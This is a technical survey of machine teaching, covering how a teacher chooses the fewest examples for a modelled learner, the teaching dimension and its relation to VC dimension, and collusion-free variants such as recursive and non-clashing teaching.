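# Machine teaching: choosing optimal lessons for a modeled learner, and what happens when the model is wrong

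## The teaching problem and its parts

Machine teaching is the study of how a teacher who knows what a learner should learn can choose the examples that teach it with the least effort. In *Machine Teaching*, Zhu (2015) defined it as the search for the best training set, given a learning algorithm and a target, and presented it as the inverse of machine learning, since the teacher starts with a model and looks for data that will produce it. Despite the name, neither the teacher nor the learner has to be a machine. The same mathematics applies whether the teacher is a tutoring program with a human student, an expert who picks documents to train a text classifier, or an attacker who sends doctored emails to a spam filter so that it learns the wrong thing.

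### A cutoff between 0 and 1

In the field's standard example, a learner has to estimate a hidden cutoff from some labelled items. An item can be any number from 0 to 1, and it is labelled "negative" if it is below the cutoff and "positive" if it is at or above it. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) calculates how many items the learner needs to estimate the cutoff to within 0.001.

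A learner that receives random items needs about 1,000 of them to find the cutoff to within about 0.001, because the cutoff could lie anywhere between the largest negative item and the smallest positive one, and n random items lie roughly 1/n apart. A learner that can choose which items to have labeled (active learning) needs about 10 questions. It repeatedly asks about the midpoint of the remaining interval and discards the half that the answer rules out, so ten questions shrink the interval to 1/1,024 of its original length. A teacher who knows the cutoff needs only two examples. If the cutoff is 0.3, a negative item at 0.2995 and a positive item at 0.3005 confine it to an interval of length 0.001. For an error of one in a million, the learner with random items would need about a million of them and the learner who asks would need about 20 questions, while the teacher would still need two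 examples.

A questioner is limited by not knowing the answers in advance. Mirenzi and Admoni (2026) show in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* that a learner who picks its own yes-or-no questions gains at most one bit per question on average, where one bit is one halving of what the learner still thinks possible. A teacher already knows how each example will be labeled and can choose examples accordingly. In the two-example lesson, the item at 0.2995 gives only about half a bit, since it removes less than a third of the interval. The item at 0.3005 then gives about nine and a half bits.

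The cutoff example makes the teacher look unusually effective, though. In Mirenzi and Admoni's simulations, the learner had to infer a hidden list of preferences, with 10 to 30 dimensions, from pairs of options in which one was marked as better. A learner choosing its own pairs took about 1.6 rounds per dimension to reach a fixed level of agreement with the hidden preferences, while a learner taught by a teacher with perfect knowledge of it took about 0.8. Teaching halved the number of rounds, which is useful, but this is a constant-factor improvement and far smaller than the gap between two examples and a thousand.

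### Why knowing the target is not enough

Machine teaching assumes that the teacher can't simply tell the learner the target, such as a cutoff of 0.3, because in the cases of interest the teacher can reach the learner only through examples. Zhu and colleagues give the case of a geologist who wants students to sort rocks into igneous, sedimentary and metamorphic. She knows the right boundaries but can't transfer them directly to the students' minds. She can choose which rock samples to show them, and if she has a good account of how students learn from samples, she can choose well. Sometimes the teacher couldn't state the target anyway. For example, someone who wants a program to extract certain facts from web pages may be able to point to perfect examples of them without being able to write down the rule.

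Zhu and colleagues compare teaching to sending a coded message. The target is the message, the lesson is the code, and the learner is the decoder. The teacher cannot change the learner, so it has to design the lesson to suit it.

The target is the concept, number or skill that the teacher wants the learner to end with. The hypothesis class is the set of all concepts the learner considers possible, which in the example means every cutoff from 0 to 1. The version space is the part of that class consistent with every example so far. After a negative item at 0.2 and a positive item at 0.6, it consists of the cutoffs above 0.2 and up to 0.6. A teaching set is a set of examples that brings the learner to the target. *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors* (Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo, 2026) starts from the strict sense of the term, in which the target must be the only hypothesis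 consistent with the examples. No finite set can do that for a cutoff that may take any value, which is why the example allowed a small error. If cutoffs and items come only in steps of 0.001, a negative item at 0.299 and a positive one at 0.300 leave only 0.300.

The remaining term is the learner model, the teacher's description of how the learner turns examples into beliefs or skills. In the cutoff example, the teacher assumes only that the learner will settle on some cutoff that fits all the examples. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, assumed no more than this, and deliberately did not assume that the teacher knows the learner's algorithm. Even this weak assumption can fail. Telle and colleagues point out that people and language models make mistakes when they check a hypothesis against an example. A learner who discards hypotheses one by one can permanently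 lose the right one through a single mistake.

### One optimization inside another

Zhu and colleagues write the general problem as two nested optimizations. Let D be the lesson and A the learner's own learning rule, so that A(D) is what the learner ends with after the lesson. The teacher looks for the D that solves

minimize Risk(A(D)) + η · Cost(D)

Risk measures how far the learner ends from the target. Cost measures the burden of the lesson on the teacher and the learner, and the weight η puts cost on the same scale as risk. The inner optimization happens inside A, since many learning programs minimize some quantity, typically their error on the examples plus a penalty on extreme answers. The teacher can't change that process, only its input D.

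Suppose the cutoff is 0.3, risk is the largest error the learner might still make, and cost is the number of examples. With no lesson, the learner might guess 1 and be off by 0.7. One positive example at exactly 0.3 rules out every higher cutoff and leaves an error of at most 0.3. Two examples close around the cutoff leave almost no error. The total to minimize is risk plus η times cost. If η is 0.01, the totals for zero, one and two examples are 0.70, 0.31 and 0.02, so two examples are best. If η is 0.5, the totals are 0.70, 0.80 and 1.00, so it is best to give no examples. *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (Zhu, 2013) found the same thing in less artificial cases, where a learner's prior beliefs can be so firm that examples change them too little to justify using them.

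Teaching cost can measure something other than the number of examples, and changing it can change where the examples go. Zhu considers a learner with poor perception, perhaps a child or a robot, who has trouble telling similar items apart. If the two examples are a distance ε apart, the cost is c/ε for a constant c, which rises steeply as they get closer. The learner's remaining uncertainty contributes log ε, so the teacher minimizes log ε + c/ε, which is smallest at ε = c. With c at 0.1, the best examples for a cutoff of 0.3 are 0.25 and 0.35. This learner ends up less certain than one with perfect perception, but moving the examples closer together would increase the cost term by more than it reduced the uncertainty term.

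Few teachers could name an exchange rate between learning and cost, so it is often more natural to fix one and optimize the other. A teacher who knows how much learning is enough solves

minimize Cost(D), subject to Risk(A(D)) ≤ ε

With an ε of 0.001 and cost as the number of examples, this is the problem that two examples solve. If the teacher insists on exact learning by a learner who keeps a version space, the answer is the teaching dimension of the target, the smallest number of examples that singles it out. A driving school that must bring each pupil up to test standard has a problem of this form. A tutor with one hour left before an exam has a different one:

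minimize Risk(A(D)), subject to Cost(D) ≤ B

B is the budget. If it allows only one example, the lesson that minimizes the largest remaining error for the cutoff of 0.3 is the positive item at 0.3.

These problems are hard to solve. The teacher chooses among combinations of items, and the number of combinations grows rapidly as items are added. Shinohara and Miyano (1990), in *Teachability in Computational Learning*, proved that finding the smallest teaching set is NP-complete even for learners who only eliminate inconsistent hypotheses, so no known method is fast on every large instance. They also gave a fast approximate method whose teaching set exceeds the smallest one by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses.

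### A set or a sequence

A learner who keeps a version space ends with the same one whatever the order of the examples, so the teacher only needs to choose a set of examples. People and the many programs that update after every example are sensitive to order, so the teacher has to choose a sequence for them.

*Iterative Machine Teaching* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2017) studies a teacher who supplies one example per round to a learner that uses gradient descent. Each example shifts the learner's parameters a step in the direction that reduces its error on that example. The goal is now the fewest rounds rather than the smallest set. Liu and colleagues note that the number of rounds depends on the learner's updating procedure as well as its hypothesis class, so two learners fitting the same kind of model can need different numbers of examples if they update differently.

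If the teacher presents examples in sequence and the learner answers questions along the way, the teacher can also replace the fixed lesson with a policy, a rule that picks the next example based on the answers so far. When the goal is to help the learner remember something, the teacher's only decision may be when to repeat an earlier example.

The choice between set and sequence matters even for the cutoff. A teacher who wants to use as few examples as possible starts at the boundary, while one who follows curriculum learning, which orders examples from easy to hard, starts far from it. In *How Do Humans Teach*, Khan, Mutlu and Zhu (2011) watched people teach a cutoff to a robot and found three distinct strategies, one of which ran from easy to hard. None of these teachers started at the boundary, according to *A Computational Teaching Theory*, a set of University of Wisconsin slides that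 discusses the study. People may be poor teachers of cutoffs, but it seems at least as likely that they had a different learner in mind, one who gets confused by borderline cases and does better starting with easy ones.

### How much the teacher knows about the learner

Zhu and colleagues arrange teaching problems by the teacher's knowledge of the learner, from full through partial to none.

A teacher with full knowledge of the learner can work out A(D) for any lesson D without trying it. For a gradient-descent learner, the teacher needs to know the starting parameters, the error measure that the learner reduces, and the learning rate, which controls how far one example moves the learner. This knowledge gives the teacher more lessons to choose from. A support vector machine, a standard classification program, puts its boundary midway between the nearest examples of opposite label. A teacher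 who knows this can teach a cutoff of 0.3 exactly with a negative item at 0.2 and a positive one at 0.4, or with items at 0.1 and 0.5. But these lessons can fail if the teacher is wrong about the learner. A learner that instead picks the lowest cutoff that fits would learn a cutoff just above 0.2 from the first pair.

A teacher with partial knowledge knows the form of the learning rule but is missing some of its numbers, such as the learning rate. Between examples, the teacher can ask the learner to predict the label of a new item and use the answer to narrow down the missing numbers, so teaching and testing alternate much as they do in a classroom. Most tutoring of people is of this kind. Partial knowledge can also go out of date. When Mirenzi and Admoni had four simulated teachers take turns without seeing one another's lessons, the number of rounds needed per dimension rose from about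 0.8 to about 1.1.

In the extreme case, the learner is a black box, and the teacher knows neither its hypotheses nor its learning rule. The teacher can give a lesson, observe how well the learner does afterwards, and try another lesson. This is workable with a program, which the teacher can reset and retrain from the beginning, but a human student can't be reset after a bad lesson.

Learners also differ in what they know about the teacher. The learners above treat a lesson like any other data. A learner who realizes that someone chose the examples to help might need only one, because the choice to place an item at 0.3 is itself a strong hint.

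### Where the theory came from

The first formal work came from computational learning theory around 1990. Shinohara and Miyano in Japan and Goldman and Kearns in the United States independently asked how few examples would lead every consistent learner to the target. A helpful teacher was new to the field, which had mostly studied learners who received random examples or asked their own questions.

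Cognitive scientists took up the subject in the 2000s for a different reason, to explain human behavior. In 2001 Tenenbaum and Griffiths proposed that a representative example of a concept is one that most strengthens a rational learner's belief in that concept. In 2008 Shafto and Goodman presented a model in which the teacher picks examples with the learner in mind and the learner reasons about why the teacher picked them. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths published the full account in 2014.

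The optimization framing dates from the 2010s. Zhu's 2013 paper drew on both lines of work, showed that the teaching dimension is a special case of minimizing loss plus effort, and allowed for learners with probabilistic beliefs and for costs other than the number of examples. By 2015 Zhu was recommending the approach for education. In slides for a talk that year, Zhu acknowledged that a teacher of people needs a cognitive model of the student and added that a "good enough" one is fine, but did not specify how good that is.

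## Teaching dimension: the fewest examples that identify a concept

For a learner who keeps a version space, the teacher's problem comes down to counting the examples needed to rule out every concept but the target. The teaching dimension has two levels, one for a single concept c and one for the whole hypothesis class C:

TD(c) = the size of the smallest teaching set for c

TD(C) = the largest TD(c) of any concept c in C

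The teacher can pick the smallest set of examples that identifies each concept, and the teaching dimension of a class is the size of that set for its hardest concept. Goldman and Kearns introduced and named this measure. Shinohara and Miyano studied the same sets, which they called keys, and asked whether the keys stay reasonably small as the items get more complex.

Both pairs required a lesson to work on every consistent learner, because otherwise the teacher and learner could agree on a code. They could number the concepts and the items in advance, and the teacher could then convey the tenth concept by showing the tenth item, whatever its label. One example would be enough to teach any concept, so the measure would be useless. A learner who is only assumed to be consistent has no such code, so the labeled examples must rule out every other concept.

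### A simple class that is hard to teach

Suppose a learner knows that at most one of three berries is poisonous. There are four possibilities, written here with 1 for a poisonous berry and 0 for a harmless one.

| Concept | Berry 1 | Berry 2 | Berry 3 | Smallest teaching set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | all three berries |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 | berry 1 |
| 010 | 0 | 1 | 0 | berry 2 |
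| 001 | 0 | 0 | 1 | berry 3 |

To teach 100, the teacher shows that berry 1 is poisonous, which rules out the other three concepts. To teach 000, the teacher can show only harmless berries, and each one rules out a single concept. Berry 1, for example, rules out only 100. So 000 needs three examples, and the teaching dimension of the class is 3.

With n berries there are n + 1 concepts, and the teaching dimension is n. No class of n + 1 concepts can have a larger teaching dimension, because each example in a smallest teaching set must rule out at least one more of the n rivals. A teacher with 100 berries must show all 100 to convey that none is poisonous, even though that rule is about as simple as a rule can be. A learner that picked its own questions would also have to ask about all 100, so the teacher has no advantage over it. Goldman and Kearns listed this among the "undesirable features"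 of their model, in which some concepts that seem easy to teach come out as extremely hard.

The concept 000 is what makes this class hard to teach. If the learner knows that exactly one berry is poisonous, 000 drops out of the class and one example teaches any of the others. Goldman and Kearns proved that whenever a class has the largest possible teaching dimension, removing one concept brings the dimension down to 1. They suggested teaching such a concept by teaching a neighboring one and then listing the items on which the two differ. Here the teacher would teach "berry 1 is poisonous" and then add that berry 1 is the exception. This is sensible, but the model doesn't include a way to communicate exceptions.

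The average number of examples needed per concept is lower. Balbach and Zeugmann, in *Recent Developments in Algorithmic Teaching*, calculate an average of 2n/(n + 1) for this class, which is 1.5 for three berries and stays below 2 for any number of berries. Other classes can have larger averages. Kushilevitz, Linial and colleagues, in *Witness sets for families of binary vectors*, proved that the average can grow as fast as the square root of the number of concepts, but no faster.

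The same effect turns up in classes that people actually use. Take items with five yes-or-no features and rules that require some features to be present, require others to be absent and ignore the rest. There are 243 such rules. Let the target be "feature 1 absent, features 2 and 5 present". Goldman and Kearns give this lesson:

| Item | Label | What the learner can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 01001 | positive | |
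| 01111 | positive | features 3 and 4 don't matter |
| 11001 | negative | feature 1 must be absent |
| 00001 | negative | feature 2 must be present |
| 01000 | negative | feature 5 must be present |

Each negative item differs from the first positive one in a single feature, so the learner can tell which feature made it negative. The five examples identify one rule out of 243, and no rule in the class needs more than six. Adding a rule that rejects every item raises the teaching dimension from 6 to 32. To teach that rule, the teacher must show all 32 possible items as negative, because for each item, another rule in the class accepts only that item.

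### How it differs from VC dimension

The VC dimension (VCD), named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the standard measure of how hard a class is to learn from random examples. A class shatters a set of items if its concepts can label those items in every possible way, and the VCD is the size of the largest set it shatters. For a given accuracy and confidence, the number of random examples a learner needs grows roughly in proportion to the VCD.

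The berry class has a VC dimension of 1. Any single berry may be poisonous or harmless, but no concept labels two berries poisonous, so the class shatters no pair. Going from three berries to 100 leaves the VC dimension at 1 but raises the teaching dimension to 100.

Random examples can suffice where a helpful teacher struggles. Shinohara and Miyano reached much the same conclusion about a similar class, writing that natural examples were more valuable there than any moderate number of examples chosen by a teacher. The difference arises because the two measures use different standards of success. The VC dimension concerns learners who may end up slightly wrong, whereas the teaching dimension requires the exact concept. If none of 100 berries is poisonous and a learner who has seen nothing suspects berry 7, that learner is already right about 99 of them. The teacher uses 100 examples to remove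 the last 1% of error. Goldman and Kearns proposed a variant in which the lesson only has to eliminate hypotheses that are wrong by more than some small amount. The two-example lesson for a cutoff used this standard.

The VC dimension can also be larger than the teaching dimension. Goldman and Kearns built a class to show this, given here with four concepts and six items.

| Concept | Items 1 to 4 | Items 5 and 6 |
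|---|---|---|
| c0 | 1000 | 00 |
| c1 | 0100 | 01 |
| c2 | 0010 | 10 |
| c3 | 0001 | 11 |

Items 5 and 6 give the concept's number in binary, so the class labels them in all four possible ways. Its VC dimension is 2, because shattering three items would take eight concepts. Each of the first four items is positive for only one concept, so a single positive example among them identifies the concept, and the teaching dimension is 1. A version with 1,024 concepts has a VC dimension of 10 but a teaching dimension of 1.

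Neither number therefore predicts the other, although for a finite class each limits how far the other can run ahead:

VCD ≤ TD × log₂|C|

TD ≤ VCD + |C| − 2^VCD

Here |C| is the number of concepts. The second limit comes from a lesson in which the teacher first shows all the items in a largest shattered set. This eliminates all but one of the 2^VCD concepts that label those items differently. The teacher then removes any other rivals one at a time. For the three berries, this limit is 1 + 4 − 2 = 3, which equals the teaching dimension.

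### Choosing examples as a covering problem

To find a smallest teaching set, the teacher can list the target's rivals, note which of them each item would rule out, and then choose the fewest items that together rule out every rival. Goldman and Kearns showed that this problem is equivalent to the set cover problem in computer science.

Suppose the target concept labels all four items, A to D, as negative, and has six rival concepts. Each rival is named after the items it labels positive, so AB labels only A and B positive.

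| Item shown | Rivals it rules out |
|---|---|
| A | AB, ABD, AC, ACD |
| B | AB, ABD, B |
| C | AC, ACD, C |
| D | ABD, ACD |

The greedy algorithm always takes the item that rules out the most remaining rivals. It starts with item A, which eliminates four. Rivals B and C remain, and no single item removes both, so the algorithm adds items B and C, for a total of three examples. Items B and C would have been enough on their own, because together they also rule out the four rivals that A eliminated.

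With N rivals, the greedy teaching set is at most about 1 + ln N times as large as the smallest one, or about 15 times as large for a million rivals. The algorithm does far better in some classes. One such class consists of rules of the form "an odd number of these features is present", with one rule for each choice of features. Goldman and Kearns proved that in this class, any item that separates the target from one remaining rival separates it from at least half of them. So with ten features, which give 1,024 rules, ten examples are always enough.

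The exact problem is NP-hard, and no fast algorithm is likely to improve much on the greedy one in general. Melder (2021), in *A Chronology of Set Cover Inapproximability Results*, traces how researchers established this limit. In 1994 Lund and Yannakakis showed, under a standard assumption about computation, that no fast algorithm can guarantee a factor below a quarter of log N. *Analytical Approach to Parallel Repetition* (2013) proved that guaranteeing a factor even a small percentage below ln N is NP-hard.

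These results are about arbitrary lists of concepts, but real subjects have more structure. For a rectangle on a grid, the teacher can write down the best lesson without any search. It consists of two opposite corners as positive examples and one point just outside each side as negative examples, which makes six examples however fine the grid is. Goldman and Kearns asked whether a compact description of the concepts would make the search easy in general. Servedio (2001) showed in *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability* that it does not, because finding an optimal lesson is NP-hard even when every concept is the overlap of two half-spaces. Servedio also showed that the teaching dimension grows exponentially for a class of fairly short logical formulas that use "and" and "or" but never "not".

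### What has to be true of the learner

A teaching set is certain to work if the teacher knows the learner's hypothesis class and the learner checks every example without error, remembers them all, and chooses a concept only by elimination. People don't meet the three conditions on the learner, and their teachers can seldom be sure of their hypothesis class.

If the learner's hypothesis class is smaller than the teacher supposes but still includes the target, the lesson works, though some of it may be unnecessary. If the class is larger, the lesson can fail. For example, a learner who thinks that two berries might be poisonous will take the positive example of berry 1 as compatible with 110 and 101 as well as 100. More examples don't always help. Goldman and Kearns have an efficient lesson for rules made of several alternatives, such as "A and B, or C and D", but it works only if the learner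 already knows how many alternatives there are, because the teacher can use examples to prove that another alternative is needed but not that there are no more.

Even a careful learner may find it hard to check without error, because there may be a huge number of concepts to compare with each example. Shinohara and Miyano studied rules that accept an item if it has at least k of certain relevant features. For n features, a teacher can quickly build a teaching set of at most 2n examples. But if a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, no fast algorithm can learn these rules from random examples. A small teaching dimension therefore means a short lesson, but the learner may still have a lot of work to do.

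In this model, the teacher can teach c if and only if the learner can hold at least TD(c) examples in memory. With room for even one fewer, some consistent learner will always end up with a wrong concept that fits everything it still remembers. Balbach and Zeugmann (2011), in *Teaching Randomized Learners with Feedback*, replaced the worst possible learner with a more typical one, which guesses at random among the concepts that fit the examples it remembers and changes its guess only when a new example contradicts it. They tested it on the berry class with 16 items and the labels reversed, so that the target accepts everything and each rival makes one exception. The table shows the average number of examples before this learner reaches the target.

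| Examples the learner remembers | Teacher sees each guess | Teacher sees nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 121 |
| 16 | 8.5 | 13.6 |

The teacher in the last column goes through the items in a fixed order and starts again at the end. Forgetting now slows the learner down but does not make teaching impossible, and seeing the learner's guesses helps most when memory is short. In the original model, seeing the guesses does not help, because a learner that only has to be consistent may jump from its current hypothesis to any other that fits. This is a serious limitation for tutoring, where the teacher relies mostly on the student's answers.

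The remaining condition, that the learner has no preference among the concepts that fit, differs from the others because it can fail without harm. A complete teaching set leaves only one concept, so a preference can't change the result. But assuming no preference makes lessons longer than they need to be. Someone who has seen 20 harmless berries will probably guess that the other 80 are harmless too. If the learner assumes that no berry is poisonous until an example shows otherwise, 000 needs no examples and every other concept needs one, so the hardest concept in the class takes one example instead of n. To save those examples, the teacher has to know what the learner prefers. Recursive and non-clashing teaching dimension are two variants that build in a convention of this kind, and they are much closer to the VC dimension. Doliwa, Fan and colleagues (2014) showed this for many natural classes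 in *Recursive Teaching Dimension, VC-Dimension and Sample Compression*, and Liu and Li (2026) proved it for the non-clashing variant in every finite class in *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension*.

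## Teaching with a convention shared by teacher and learner

A learner who knows how the teacher picks examples can learn from the choice of examples as well as from their labels. Consider the class of concepts in which at most one of three berries is poisonous. A literal learner, who learns only from the labels, has to see all three berries before concluding that none is poisonous. A learner who knows that the teacher will show the poisonous berry if there is one can conclude the same from a lesson with one harmless berry or no examples at all. With this convention, the teacher can teach any concept in the class with at most one example.

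The saving disappears if only one side follows the convention. When the teacher shows that berry 1 is harmless and stops, a literal learner still has three candidates: berry 2, berry 3 or none. With 100 berries, the same lesson leaves the literal learner with 100 candidates out of 101. A learner who follows the convention may also meet a teacher who doesn't, and who happens to start with a harmless berry. That learner will decide at once that all the berries are safe and, if one is poisonous, will stay wrong until it appears.

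### Ruling out secret codes

Some conventions are too powerful to count as teaching. For example, a teacher and learner could number the items and the concepts in advance, then use an item as a code for a concept. Learning theorists call this collusion. The original teaching dimension excludes such codes by requiring a lesson to work on every learner consistent with the examples, but this also excludes the sensible convention about berries.

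In 1996 Goldman and Mathias proposed a weaker requirement, which most later models satisfy. Let T(C) be the teacher's lesson for the concept C, and let L(S) be what the learner concludes from a set of examples S. The pair is free of collusion if

L(S) = C whenever S contains T(C) and C fits every example in S

Once the lesson has taught the learner the right concept, more true examples must not lead the learner away from it. The berry convention meets this requirement, because a learner who has seen one harmless berry and concluded that none is poisonous will keep that conclusion after seeing more harmless berries.

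A code usually fails the test. Suppose "berry 1 is harmless" stands for "none is poisonous", and "berry 2 is harmless" stands for "berry 3 is poisonous". Each message works on its own. But a learner who sees both has the complete lesson for both concepts, and both concepts fit everything shown, so the test would require the learner to stick to two different conclusions at once.

### Recursive teaching

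Zilles and colleagues introduced recursive teaching in 2011. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Recursive Teaching Dimension of Finite VC Classes* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2017) defines it as a procedure that removes concepts from a class in stages. At each stage, the teacher removes all the concepts with the smallest teaching sets, then repeats the process with those that remain. A concept's lesson has to rule out only the other concepts still present at its stage. The recursive teaching dimension (RTD) is the largest number of examples that any of these lessons requires.

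For the three berries, the first stage removes the three concepts with a poisonous berry, each of which can be taught with one example. Only "none is poisonous" remains, so it needs no examples. The RTD is therefore 1, compared with a teaching dimension of 3. The learner works through the same stages and, if several concepts fit the examples, picks the one that the procedure removed last, because the teacher would have given a different lesson for any of the others.

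The teacher and learner need to share only the procedure and the hypothesis class, because the learner can work out the stages from these. Disagreeing about the class causes errors in some cases but not others. For example, the teacher may assume that at most one of three berries is poisonous, while the learner thinks there may be two. The learner's procedure removes the three two-berry concepts first, then the three one-berry concepts, and finally "none". After seeing that berry 1 is poisonous, this learner correctly picks "only berry 1". A literal learner with the same beliefs would be left with three candidates, so here the convention makes the lesson work despite the teacher's mistake.

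Now suppose the learner also considers it possible that all three berries are poisonous. Adding this one concept makes every combination possible. Each of the eight concepts now needs three examples, so the procedure removes them all in a single stage, and the learner has no order to go by. When the learner is shown that berry 1 is poisonous, four candidates remain, and the learner has no basis for choosing among them.

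### Preference-based teaching

In 2017, Gao and colleagues proposed a more flexible convention called preference-based teaching, in which the learner ranks the concepts and picks the highest-ranked one that fits the examples. The ranking may leave some pairs of concepts unordered, but it must not contain a cycle, such as A above B, B above C and C above A. The teacher has to rule out only the other concepts that the learner doesn't rank below the target.

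The learner and teacher now have to share a ranking, which can be easier to agree on than the exact hypothesis class. A learner who prefers concepts with fewer poisonous berries will pick "only berry 1" after seeing that berry 1 is poisonous, whether it considers at most one, two or three poisonous berries possible. This also seems closer to a human tutor's situation, since a tutor may know that students tend to try simple rules first but could hardly list every rule they might consider.

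For finite classes, the hardest concept under the best ranking needs exactly as many examples as the RTD, so the added flexibility doesn't shorten the longest lesson. Kirkpatrick, Simon and Zilles (2019) write in *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching* that the newer model was introduced because recursive teaching doesn't apply to many interesting infinite classes.

### Non-clashing teaching

Kirkpatrick, Simon and Zilles asked how short lessons can be while still passing Goldman and Mathias's test. Their answer is non-clashing teaching, in which the teacher must choose lessons so that no two concepts clash. Two concepts clash if each fits the other's lesson. The non-clashing teaching dimension (NCTD) is the length of the longest lesson when the teacher chooses lessons that make this length as small as possible.

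They proved that a set of lessons passes the test with some learner if and only if no two concepts clash. If two concepts clash, both fit the combined examples from their two lessons, so a learner given those examples would have to settle on both concepts, which is impossible. If none clash, the learner can look for a concept that fits every example and whose whole lesson is among the examples. At most one concept can meet both conditions. Therefore, no collusion-free model can have a smaller worst-case lesson size than the NCTD.

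This is how it works for two berries when any combination is possible:

| Concept | Lesson | Other concept that fits the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| neither is poisonous | berry 1 is harmless | only berry 2 |
| only berry 1 | berry 2 is harmless | neither |
| both are poisonous | berry 1 is poisonous | only berry 1 |
| only berry 2 | berry 2 is poisonous | both |

One example is enough for each concept, while recursive teaching needs two. After "berry 1 is harmless", the learner chooses "neither" over "only berry 2". After the other three lessons, it chooses "only berry 1" over "neither", "both" over "only berry 1", and "only berry 2" over "both". These choices form a cycle, so no single ranking of the concepts could produce them.

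The learner has to know the whole list of lessons, because nothing about berries suggests that "berry 2 is harmless" should mean "berry 1 is poisonous". One example conveys two facts because the teacher's choice of berry carries information as well as the label, which looks a lot like a code. The lesson still passes the Goldman–Mathias test, which excludes codes that break down when the learner sees more evidence, because further true examples never change what the learner concludes. The test therefore allows even codes that no learner would ever guess, and Kirkpatrick and colleagues acknowledge that there is no general definition of collusion. For teaching people, the NCTD is better read as a lower limit on lesson length than as a plan for a lesson.

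That limit can still be high. If two concepts differ on only one berry, at least one of their lessons must include that berry, or the lessons would clash. When every combination of n berries is a possible concept, each concept has n such neighbors, so the average lesson must contain at least n/2 examples. Kirkpatrick and colleagues showed that lessons of n/2 examples, rounded up, are enough. For ten berries, the best convention allowed by the test shortens the longest lesson from ten examples to five.

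Finding the best list of lessons can also be hard. Kirkpatrick and colleagues proved that even deciding whether one example per concept is enough is NP-hard. The same question for recursive teaching has a fast algorithm.

### Preferences that change during the lesson

All these conventions treat the lesson as a set. *Preference-Based Batch and Sequential Teaching* (2020), by Mansouri and colleagues, describes them in one framework, in which the learner moves to the concept it prefers among those that fit the lesson. A learner with no preferences gives the ordinary teaching dimension, one with a fixed ranking gives the RTD, and one whose ranking may depend on which concepts are still possible gives the NCTD.

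In the sequential version, which Mansouri and colleagues first published in 2019, the preference can also depend on the learner's current hypothesis. For example, a learner might make the smallest change that accommodates each new example. Suppose the learner is told that berry 1 is harmless. A learner who believed that all three berries were poisonous will now believe that only berries 2 and 3 are. A learner who believed that none was poisonous will still believe that. The same example leads to two different conclusions, which can't happen with a fixed ranking.

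If any combination of ten berries is possible and this learner is wrong about two of them, the teacher needs only two examples. Tutors do this when they correct mistakes, and the teacher must know what the learner currently believes. Mansouri and colleagues also found preferences of this sequential kind for which the number of examples grows only in proportion to the VC dimension. Nobody has proved that such a limit holds for recursive or non-clashing teaching in general.

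### How shared conventions compare with VC dimension

The ordinary teaching dimension can be far larger than the VC dimension (VCD), as it is for 100 berries. A teacher and learner who cooperate should be able to do better. In 2015 Simon and Zilles asked whether the recursive teaching dimension (RTD) is always at most some constant times the VCD, and the question is still open.

Hu and colleagues list two large families of structured classes in which the RTD never exceeds the VCD. One consists of maximum classes, which contain as many concepts as their VCD allows. The other consists of classes in which the intersection of any two concepts is also a concept in the class. They also report that in a large class of random concepts, the RTD is almost certain to be smaller than the VCD.

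There are exceptions, however, and Manfred Warmuth found the smallest, which has five items and ten concepts. The table lists the items each concept labels positive and a lesson made up of two of those items.

| Concept with two positive items | Lesson | Concept with three positive items | Lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 4 |
| 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 2, 3, 5 | 3, 5 |
| 3, 4 | 3, 4 | 1, 3, 4 | 1, 4 |
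| 4, 5 | 4, 5 | 2, 4, 5 | 2, 5 |
| 1, 5 | 1, 5 | 1, 3, 5 | 1, 3 |

The concepts in the class label every pair of items in all four possible ways but no three items in all eight, so the VCD is 2. For any pair, two concepts label both items positive, two label both negative, three label only the first positive, and three label only the second positive. Since at least two concepts share each labeling, two examples never single out a concept. Recursive teaching therefore needs three examples at its first stage, and the RTD is 3.

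The lessons in the table don't clash, so the NCTD is only 2. For example, "items 1 and 3 are positive" fits both 1, 3, 5 and 1, 3, 4. The learner knows to choose 1, 3, 5, because the lesson for 1, 3, 4 would have been items 1 and 4. The four measures compare as follows:

| Class | VCD | TD | RTD | NCTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at most one of n berries is poisonous | 1 | n | 1 | 1 |
| any combination of n berries | n | n | n | n/2, rounded up |
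| Warmuth's class | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The largest known ratio of RTD to VCD is 5/3, in classes that Chen and colleagues found in 2016 with the help of automated solvers. Disproving the conjecture would require classes in which the ratio grows without limit. Combining small classes into larger ones can't raise the ratio above the highest among them, because the RTD of a combination is at most the sum of the RTDs, while its VCD equals the sum of the VCDs.

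The best general upper bound comes from Hu and colleagues. For a finite class with VC dimension d, they proved

RTD ≤ 39.3752d² − 3.6330d

Earlier bounds grew exponentially with the VCD. The new bound is still very loose when the VCD is small. For a VCD of 2, it allows 150 examples, but Chen and colleagues had already proved that six are enough, and no known class with that VCD needs more than three.

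Hu and colleagues proved this bound by finding one concept that is easy to teach. In each round, their method picks a group of labeled items that leaves as few concepts as possible, but at least one. If the remaining concepts could still label some other items in too many ways, swapping those items into the group would have left even fewer concepts, contradicting the choice of group. Each round therefore leaves a simpler class. The number of rounds and the number of examples per round both grow at most in proportion to d, so the total number of examples grows at most in proportion to d². Removing concepts never raises the VCD, so the same bound holds at every stage of recursive teaching.

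The greedy algorithm for set cover finds a short lesson for a given target. All the general bounds on the RTD rely in some form on a greedy method that chooses the target too. *Lower Bounds for Greedy Teaching Set Constructions* (Compton, Pabbaraju and Zhivotovskiy, 2025) constructs a class of rectangles in the plane, with a VCD of at most 4, for which a greedy method that picks one item at a time produces lessons whose length grows with the logarithm of the number of concepts. Repeatedly picking any item on which the remaining concepts disagree, and keeping the smaller group, does just as well.

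Picking more items at a time helps, but the lessons can still grow with the number of concepts. Compton and colleagues found classes in which they do, though only as the logarithm of the logarithm of that number, for groups of two items and for groups as large as a small fraction of d. These classes do contain concepts with short lessons, but the method misses them, so the result counts against the method with small groups and not against the conjecture.

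### The non-clashing dimension in 2026

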